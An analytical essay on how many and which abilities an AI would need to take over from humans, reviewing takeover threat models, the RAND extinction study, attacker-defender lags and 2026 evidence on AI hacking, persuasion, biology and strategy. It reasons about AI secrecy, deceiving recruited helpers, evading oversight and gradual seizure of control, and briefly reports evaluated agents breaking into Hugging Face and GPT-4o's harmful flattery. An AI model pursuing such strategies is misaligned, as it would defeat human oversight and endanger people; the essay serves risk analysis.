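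Members of the reading group disagreed about how much of human power comes from intelligence. One argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet, because they lacked today's accumulated knowledge and technology. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge, an AI trained on human writing starts with a great deal of that knowledge, but without the factories and institutions that put it to use.

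### The case that a few abilities are enough

An AI could have what Sotala calls a crucial capability without superintelligence or self-improvement. Sotala focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare because an AI could use them to do major damage, but says there are no doubt other crucial capabilities.

In reply to critics who say that intelligence has many dimensions, Sotala argues that only those relevant to a takeover matter. This leaves open how many are relevant, which might be three or thirty.

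Sotala's example scenarios suggest that the number of abilities needed depends on the outcome. In one, escaped AI systems with crucial capabilities do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In another, crucial capabilities give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, but that AI is Google's trusted strategic adviser. Its advice makes the company steadily more powerful, and code that only the AI fully understands sabotages rival AI projects. The AI may be weak at many things, but Google's staff, money and data centres can make up for that.

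The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) claims in *Human ≠ AGI* that an AI need only be superior to humans in "a few strategic domains" to be dangerous, but he doesn't say which domains or how many. The rest of the paper gives this claim some indirect support by arguing that human intelligence isn't fully general. Humans dominate other animals without being able to do everything those animals can, so one kind of creature can dominate another without matching all its abilities.

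The important word in Yampolskiy's claim is "strategic". He gives examples of things that AI can do and people can't, such as predicting from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, but that ability would be of little use in a war. He also suggests that an agent combining all the skills machines had in 2020 would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. That average gives no extra weight to the problems that decide a conflict.

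An ability is strategic only if people can't escape its effects by refusing to take part, or can't do so without unbearable losses. In the *Superintelligence* reading group, one member worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets for good before they let that happen. The trading AI's strength depends on other people continuing to trade with it and to recognise what it owns.

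Hacking and biological weapons pass this test better than trading does. A modern country can't disconnect all its computers for long without causing much of the damage an attacker would want to cause. People can isolate themselves from an epidemic, but somebody still has to grow and deliver food. It is less clear whether social manipulation passes. People can't easily stop listening to one another, though they might learn to distrust messages from strangers and machines.

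Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in one dangerous field would be enough to cause large-scale harm. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one such field and mediocre everywhere else. Its main example is a malicious expert who uses a model with strong biological abilities to develop a weapon. The expert supplies the plan, the laboratory and the physical work, so the example shows what a person and an AI could do together. An AI acting on its own initiative would also have to find such a person, or deceive one.

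Cyberattacks are a better example of a narrow ability that is dangerous by itself, since an AI could do most of the work over a network. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that the danger comes from the characteristics of cyberspace and from abilities that AI systems already have, and criticises earlier writing for attributing it to the nature of a hostile superintelligence.

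### The case that an AI would need many abilities

Sceptics argue that defeating humans would be difficult. About eight billion people already have general intelligence, and none of them can conquer the world. An AI's opponents would begin with nearly all the world's resources, and they can live and fight without computers or even electricity. Until the AI openly rebels, its developers can also study, alter or delete it. Being as clever as a human, or somewhat cleverer, isn't obviously enough to overcome these obstacles.

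They add that every complex program has bugs and every person has flaws, so an advanced AI will presumably have some too. Developers fix the flaws that make an AI worse at its job. They have much less reason to notice flaws that would only matter in a war against humanity, because nobody employs an AI to fight one. An AI that is excellent at programming or science might therefore still be bad at defeating humans.

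Conquest seems to have a lot in common with ordinary work. Companies want AI systems that can plan, persuade customers, protect networks, develop technology, operate machinery and run large organisations. A system that could run a multinational company would probably have many of the skills it needed to seize power, so developers could train those skills without intending to. But a company mostly deals with people who want to cooperate because it pays them, and it can rely on courts and police. An AI attempting a takeover would have to do similar work while people tried to stop it, so experience of running a company would only partly prepare it.

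Sceptics also argue that intelligence can't replace experiments. Some problems are too complex to calculate exactly, and others depend on facts the AI doesn't have. A plan that relied on a new technology would probably require trials, which take time, use equipment and sometimes fail visibly. So an AI that relied on technology research, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, would also need access to laboratories and a way to keep the work secret. A plan that used only existing technology would avoid much of this problem.

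### Could one system lead in every area?

If a takeover needs many abilities, a single system may be unlikely to have them all. Suppose a takeover required being in the top 0.1% of the world at each of several independent skills. With three such skills, about eight of the world's 8.2 billion people would qualify. With four, there would be less than a 1% chance that anyone did.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real numbers would be higher than if skills were independent. The skills of AI systems may be even more closely correlated. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If skills were perfectly correlated, one system in a thousand would be in the top 0.1% at every skill a takeover required, however many there were.

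But improving at everything doesn't end specialisation. Nearly all children become more capable between ten and twenty, yet the best surgeon is hardly ever the best military commander. A specialised chess program also beats a general chatbot at chess. A general AI system could therefore be better than every human at every relevant skill, but worse at each skill than an AI system specialised in it.

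This would matter a great deal if people controlled the specialised systems. The AI would then have to defeat humans equipped with the best available system for each task, rather than unaided humans. For this reason, some sceptics worry less about how capable AI becomes than about whether one system or group gets far ahead of all the others. A hostile group of specialised AI systems could have all the necessary abilities between them. But they would also have to share an aim and coordinate without being caught, which none of them may have been built to do.

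### A minimum level with a few great strengths

Morris and colleagues offer a way to combine the two positions. They think complex attacks need several skills together, but don't claim that an AI must be superhuman at all of them. They rank a system's capability floor in levels, starting with "Emerging". They leave open whether an AI with a higher floor, such as "Competent", and the right strengths could pose dangers that people had expected only from much more advanced AI.

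On this view, an AI must reach the floor in every ability before its strengths can decide the contest. The AI in the earlier example scored 9 in hacking, 9 in persuasion and 1 in repair. If its plan requires a score of at least 2 in everything, it fails, and a higher hacking score won't help. If it raises its repair score to 2, its hacking and persuasion can then decide the contest, even though the humans are still twice as good at repair.

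Most steps in a long plan probably require only competence. An AI that rents computers, keeps accounts and answers messages must do these things well enough that nothing goes wrong, but it gains little from doing them brilliantly. So a takeover may need many abilities, as the sceptics argue, but only a few superior ones, as Sotala and Yampolskiy argue. A small improvement in an AI's worst ability could therefore be a warning sign, because it could make a plan possible even if the AI's strengths, which tend to get the attention, had not changed.

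An AI may need more skill at staying free of human control than at anything else. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down before it could cause a catastrophe of that kind. These abilities do no damage directly, but they let an AI survive long enough to use the ones that do, and one serious lapse in hiding could end the attempt. Axios also notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

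### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer's team, is the most systematic attempt to work out what an AI would need to defeat humans. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try.

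The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on all three cases, which failed or succeeded for different reasons. For nuclear war, the team considered a government giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make them, and an AI taking control without permission. It found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer explains that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and that the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. More skill at hacking or deception wouldn't change this, because the limit is on what the weapons can do.

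With pathogens, the main constraint is what the AI could do. It would have to complete a long series of steps, and would need human helpers or generally capable robots for the physical ones. It would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who maintained its infrastructure were dying. The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this case, but couldn't rule it out. The scenario involving very potent greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis, but it was unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects.

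From these cases the team drew up four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

1. It must have the aim of causing extinction.
2. It must gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It must persuade people to help and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It must be able to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail to cause human extinction, however well it met the others. It also thought someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps by accident. The first requirement is an aim, so only the other three are in doubt for an AI that is already hostile.

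Persuasion and secrecy are a single item on the list, but they work against each other. An AI that can't do physical tasks can recruit people to do them, but each recruit might realise what is happening and report it. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The plan would then have a 36% chance of staying secret with 20 recruits, and less than a 1% chance with 100. To have an even chance of staying secret with 100 recruits, the AI would have to keep each one's chance of reporting it below 0.7%. An AI that needs more human helpers to make up for its missing abilities must therefore be better at deceiving them.

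According to the report, a real attacker might combine methods. Each method could then be weaker than it would need to be alone, because another would deal with the survivors. But the attacker would need moderate ability in several fields instead of extreme ability in one.

Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND chose. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about, since examining three methods can't rule out a fourth. A reader of the objection replied that it should have described another method, and that RAND had limited its scope on purpose. Both points are reasonable, but RAND has the greater burden of proof because it was testing a claim about all possible scenarios, which needs more support than three cases can give.

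Its other objection is that those who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered. This shows that taking control can require very few deaths, but Germany still needed more than the ability to bomb a city. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. Germany went on to govern it with a large administration, and still lost control within five years. An AI that could destroy a city but could not occupy or govern the country would be in a weaker position.

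### Why the necessary level depends on the defences

Sotala suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at a crucial capability to pose a given level of danger, and points out that the answer depends on circumstances. For instance, how much skill in biological attack would be a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against it. An AI could therefore become dangerous without improving its hacking or biological skills if defences got worse, or stay harmless while improving quickly if defences kept up.

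Suppose an attacker's ability doubles every T months, and the defender's ability follows the same path L months later. The attacker's ability is then always 2^(L/T) times the defender's. The table shows this ratio for three cases, and the attacker's chance of winning if each side's chance equals its share of their combined ability. The numbers are invented.

| Doubling time | Defenders' delay | Attacker's lead | Attacker's chance |
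|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.4 times | 59% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 16 times | 94% |

In this model, the outcome depends on how long the defenders take to respond compared with how quickly the attacker's ability grows, not on the attacker's absolute level of ability. A delay that was tolerable when AI improved slowly can therefore become dangerous when it improves quickly. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could endanger power grids and banks before their defences caught up. They suggest tracking which abilities are growing fastest so that governments can strengthen the most vulnerable systems in advance.

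The delay also varies between fields. A programmer may fix a software flaw in a day, but some organisations will take months to install the fix. Scientists can design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it take longer. Nobody has a comparable defence against persuasion. So an AI equally far ahead of people in all three fields might still be much more dangerous in one of them.

Defenders can sometimes get ahead by using a new AI system to find weaknesses before attackers have access to it. In the model, this makes the delay negative. If defenders were three months ahead and ability doubled every six months, the attacker's chance would fall to 41%. This works well against human criminals but less well when the new system is itself the attacker, because defenders would then have to rely on older systems or on the one they were defending against.

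People can also lower the level of ability an AI would need by giving it access. An AI that had to break into a company's systems would need to be very good at hacking, while one that already ran them would not. Sotala lists reasons people might release an AI or put it in charge of something, including competition, ideology, crime and confidence that it is safe. An AI that officially only gives advice could be in control in practice if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. An AI could also gain physical access suddenly. RAND has warned that a software update might one day make millions of robots serve an AI adversary.

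The abilities an AI would need to win also depend on how quickly people can recognise an attack and agree on what to do. An attack that a well-prepared government could contain in a day might cripple one that spent a week arguing over who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president.

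### What each outcome requires

RAND's requirements are for causing human extinction, and some of them don't apply if the AI has a different goal. The table shows how the three requirements that are abilities apply to each of the four outcomes that "overpowering humans" can mean.

| Ability | Mass harm | Coercion | Lasting control | Survival without humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling dangerous physical systems | Needed once | Needed for as long as the threat lasts | Needed indefinitely | Needed, including the systems that support the AI |
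| Persuading people and hiding | Needed until the attack | Needed to protect the AI from a first strike | Persuasion needed throughout | Needed until people are gone |
| Operating without people | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed while people obey | Needed indefinitely |

The case that a few abilities could be enough is strongest for mass harm, where the attacker often needs to succeed only once. One great strength could be enough if the AI's other abilities were adequate and it either avoided notice until it acted or attacked faster than anyone could respond.

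Coercion needs more judgement. An AI that could shut down a power grid would also have to convince people that it could do so again, and that it would stop if they gave in. If it misjudged what they feared or how they made decisions, they might fight when it expected them to surrender. A narrow hacking system with little understanding of people might therefore do a lot of damage without winning any concessions.

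To keep lasting control, an AI would have to govern. It would need to notice resistance early, settle disputes among the people working for it, keep essential services running and deal with rival AI systems. RAND's list leaves out the ability to govern because an attacker who intends to kill everyone doesn't need it. The sceptics' case is strongest when the outcome in question is lasting control, and Transformer, which argues that narrow AI can be dangerous, accepts that loss of control depends on general intelligence.

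An AI could perhaps acquire control gradually, without a war. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes a superhuman AI that rapidly destroys humanity from one that slowly accumulates power and resources because its greater intelligence makes them easier to obtain. Sotala describes a version in which companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI systems until they depend on those systems. Many of the systems begin as narrow AI. They need no skill with weapons, and people make up for their weaknesses for years because doing so is profitable. By the time people want to reverse the process, the systems may have become much more general. But people could still reverse it early on, and they would have a reason to if a system performed an important function badly.

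Surviving without humans requires the most abilities and allows the fewest substitutes for missing ones. An AI pursuing any of the other outcomes can get people to do what it can't by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Once humans are gone, it has to do everything itself, including tasks it was always bad at and that nobody had associated with conflict, such as replacing a failed transformer or cleaning a cooling system.

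## Where AI systems are strong and weak now

Most plans for defeating humans would need an AI to work alone for long periods, break into computers, persuade people and outthink opponents, and some would also need skill in biology. Researchers measured all of these abilities in the past year, but they measured some much better than others. In nearly all the tests, nobody was trying to stop the AI.

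### Working alone on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. It also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

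The growth rate is better established than the 27-hour horizon. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's speed usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

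Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

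Forecasters have found the measure hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure is close to her January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

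A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for an AI that has to avoid being caught. If the chance of failing were the same in every hour of work, a system with a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour task would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about nine hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of about 23 minutes.

AI systems do worse on real work than on benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures that OpenAI published two months later. Without human help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs,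 but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A 46% success rate on those research tasks implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80% success. Naam calculates that, for similar models, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest systems in September, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for real work. The 26.7 hours is probably too high, because Naam derived it from a general index of AI capability, and METR's own figure is about that long at only 50% success. But even a nine-hour benchmark horizon would be more than 40 times as long as the one for real work.

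Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A conflict would be even harder for an AI than office work. METR's tasks stay the same while the model works on them, but a defender who noticed an intruder would change passwords and disconnect machines. The AI would then have to redo work it had finished. A long time horizon is therefore most useful for preparation that nobody notices.

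### Finding flaws in software and codes

AI's advantage over human experts is clearest in work where a computer can confirm that an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remained impractical. The researcher who supervised the work wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on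 organising the project.

The model's other main result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Cryptographers often study such versions. This one had 7 of the usual 10 rounds, and the model sped up the best attack on it by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still useless in practice, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

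At first the model wouldn't work on the problem, and wrote that there was nothing easy left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to treat such problems as impossible, and later had to stop it from looking for simple attacks and from switching to another cipher. Three days after the last of these messages, it produced the central idea. The model had the skill to improve on years of published work, but it needed a person to get it started and keep it on the problem. That is a weakness in an AI acting alone, though perhaps not a lasting one, since a few sentences from the researcher were enough to overcome it.

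The Hacker News (2026) reports how five models did on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Each model broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength ones. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

HAWK's designers withdrew it in response. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Greg Wetmore (2026) considers this good news because the review process caught the flaw before anyone relied on the scheme. That is true of HAWK, but the defenders had two advantages they wouldn't have in a conflict. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it, and no working system had to change. A hostile AI would keep its discovery secret, and replacing a cipher that banks and governments already use would take far longer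 than withdrawing a proposal.

Defenders also have more checking to do than attackers, who can often check a method by trying it. A defender has to confirm each reported flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, although the model had devised it in a week. Anthropic adds that people already struggle to keep up with the software bugs that models find.

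In October 2026, the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its programming language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. So flaws in software that most websites use did little damage in the first few days, at least when defenders found them first and were willing to take sites offline.

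AI agents have also carried out successful attacks outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI or a human. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each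 group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

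The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted how much opinion moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. An AI might therefore have no advantage in a phone call or a meeting, where it would have to speak at a pace people can follow.

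The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This would be a serious problem for an AI that needed lasting political support, but it would hardly matter if the AI only needed a technician to approve a request that day.

Secrecy seems to weaken persuasion much more. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The two studies are consistent if persuasion depends on the amount of information,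 because a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up has few chances to supply any. A hostile AI would then have to give up secrecy to persuade people effectively.

In both studies, the listener had no one else to consult, but a government official whom an AI was trying to persuade could ask a colleague or another AI system before acting. The AI would also have to get past whatever controls who can contact the official, and then hold the official's attention. Warning people may not help much, though. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.

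Short conversations between strangers also leave out emotional attachment. Transformer gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery may have played a significant role in several suicides. This kind of influence builds up over time and affects a few people very strongly, so measuring the average change in political opinion would mostly miss it.

### Biology

Written tests are a particularly poor guide to biological ability because so much of the work is physical. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of tasks.

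A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size and about half the people in each succeeded at a task, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points. The models are also more than a year old, which is long enough for several doublings on METR's measure. And the trial tested beginners, while the concern raised in Transformer is about a malicious expert, who already has the practical skills and might gain more from an AI's knowledge.

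Later evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own assessments. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

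These assessments concern how much a model could help a person, so they don't show that an AI could carry out an attack itself. Neither the assessments nor the trial includes the people who would try to stop an attack, such as suppliers who refuse suspicious orders or health officials who notice an outbreak.

### Strategy against opponents

Strategy may be the most important ability for lasting control, but it has the least public evidence. The best-known result against people is from 2022, when Meta's system CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and can break their promises. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But its developers built it for Diplomacy, combining a language model with a planning system designed around the game's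 rules, while opponents in a real conflict can do things that no set of rules covers.

More recent wargames mostly set models against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed, both useful skills for an attacker. But they never chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and their threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. An AI that behaved like this in a real conflict would be bad at coercion. Since no humans took part, the games can't show whether the models would beat humans.

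AI systems have made cruder mistakes when bargaining with people. Toner describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff. When someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said only that it would consider the offer. When staff began asking for tungsten cubes, it stocked metal objects without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. Current models would probably avoid those particular errors. But the staff were mostly amusing themselves, and an enemy would search much harder for such mistakes.

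### Are the gaps closing?

AI now looks strongest at finding technical flaws, strong at persuading people through text, and weaker at long real-world tasks and anything that depends on judgement. Toner expects this unevenness to last, partly because some skills are hard to check automatically.

Some of the November measurements fit that expectation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on skills that are harder to check.

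Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd has collected trends for skills that are hard to check:

- On a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' scores have risen steadily since 2023. If the trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.
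- On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any task in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.
- On a test of research taste, meaning the ability to choose informative experiments, progress accelerated around the start of 2026.

Todd's explanation is that some skills are easier to check than others, so the usual training methods still work on the less checkable ones but take longer, and some of what a model learns from mathematics and code carries over to them. Todd thinks these skills are only a couple of years behind, and that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many of them. He says research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

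Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the gap between an AI's own skills from the gap between AI and people. If judgement followed the same path as programming, two years later, then at METR's current doubling rate an AI could always handle programming tasks roughly a hundred times as long as the judgement tasks it could handle. The AI would stay as uneven as Toner expects, but its judgement would still pass the human level two years after its programming did, as Todd expects. The gap between AI and people usually matters more in a conflict with humans, so a weakness of this kind would protect people for about two years.

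That period could be shorter if AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. At twice the speed, a two-year lag would last one year. Lifland and colleagues now think that 2027 will probably bring AI researchers so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI ones. However, the lag shrinks only if the weak skills also improve faster. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and METR found models lacking in this kind of judgement.

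Todd's trends are good evidence against the idea that AI will stay bad at tasks a computer can't check. They are much weaker evidence about conflict, because none of the tests includes an opponent. A model could complete all of the legal tasks, rather than 16% of them, without facing a lawyer who is trying to trick it. Toner says models are becoming somewhat harder to manipulate, but people who put in time and effort can still manipulate them. She also distinguishes between getting on with one person by text, which AI already does well, and managing a group of people with conflicting interests over months or years. An AI would need to manage such groups in order to govern.

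Unevenness affects the defenders' AI systems too. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, people should work hard now on using AI to protect networks and detect epidemics, because those abilities could otherwise lag behind. If all abilities improved together, people could wait for AI to become good at these tasks.

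## How each side can fill its gaps

An AI that is bad at a task may still be able to get it done. It could use one of its strengths instead, learn the missing skill, work with another AI that has it, or get people to do the task. People have the same options, and they can also use AI systems of their own.

### Using a strength in place of a missing skill

Chess is the clearest example of substitution. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov was much better at looking at a board and judging which side had the advantage. Deep Blue used a fairly crude formula for this, but applied it to about 200 million positions a second.

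A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, ways to play the next four moves, counting each side's moves separately. The computer plays these out, scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. It doesn't have to recognise that a bishop is in danger if it looks far enough ahead to find the move that captures the bishop. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, enough to look between six and seven moves ahead if it tried every line. By dropping a line as soon as it found a strong enough reply, it could look up to twice as far.

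Someone who argued in 1990 that a computer would need a grandmaster's judgement to beat a grandmaster was therefore wrong. The same argument about Go would have been nearly right. A Go player has about 250 legal moves for much of the game, so 36 billion positions cover only four or five moves ahead, and nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring a position. Search still helped, but programs caught up with the best players only after researchers trained neural networks to judge positions, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

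Deep Blue knew the rules exactly, saw the whole board and could try any number of bad moves in its calculations without losing a piece. Looking for flaws in software is fairly similar, because an attacker can copy a program and try millions of inputs in private. Persuading a particular official is harder to rehearse, because an AI can't send the official a thousand messages and keep the best one when the first clumsy message might give it away. It could practise on a simulated official, but the simulation would only be as good as the AI's understanding of people, which may be the gap it is trying to fill.

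In research, an AI that is bad at choosing experiments could partly compensate by running every one that looked faintly promising. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in five and the AI's work one time in fifty, the AI needs ten times as many experiments for the same number of successes. That hardly matters when each experiment takes a minute on one computer, but it could make this approach impractical when each takes a month on ten thousand computers.

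The AI must also recognize its own weaknesses. The Anthropic model that eventually improved the attack on AES at first underestimated its abilities, and another system could just as easily overestimate its own. An AI that wrongly thought it understood its opponents would have no reason to look for a substitute for that understanding.

### Learning the missing skill

An AI might be able to remove a weakness instead of working around it. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, covers three forms that Bostrom says superintelligence could take: a mind like a human's but much faster, a large number of lesser minds working together, and a mind that can do things human minds can't. Each is good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. But any of them could eventually build the other two, so they have the same indirect reach.

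The same reasoning applies to an AI with uneven abilities. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses it to build its own social skills. An AI's weaknesses limit only what it can do without first building new abilities, and all of them may be temporary if it is good enough at AI research.

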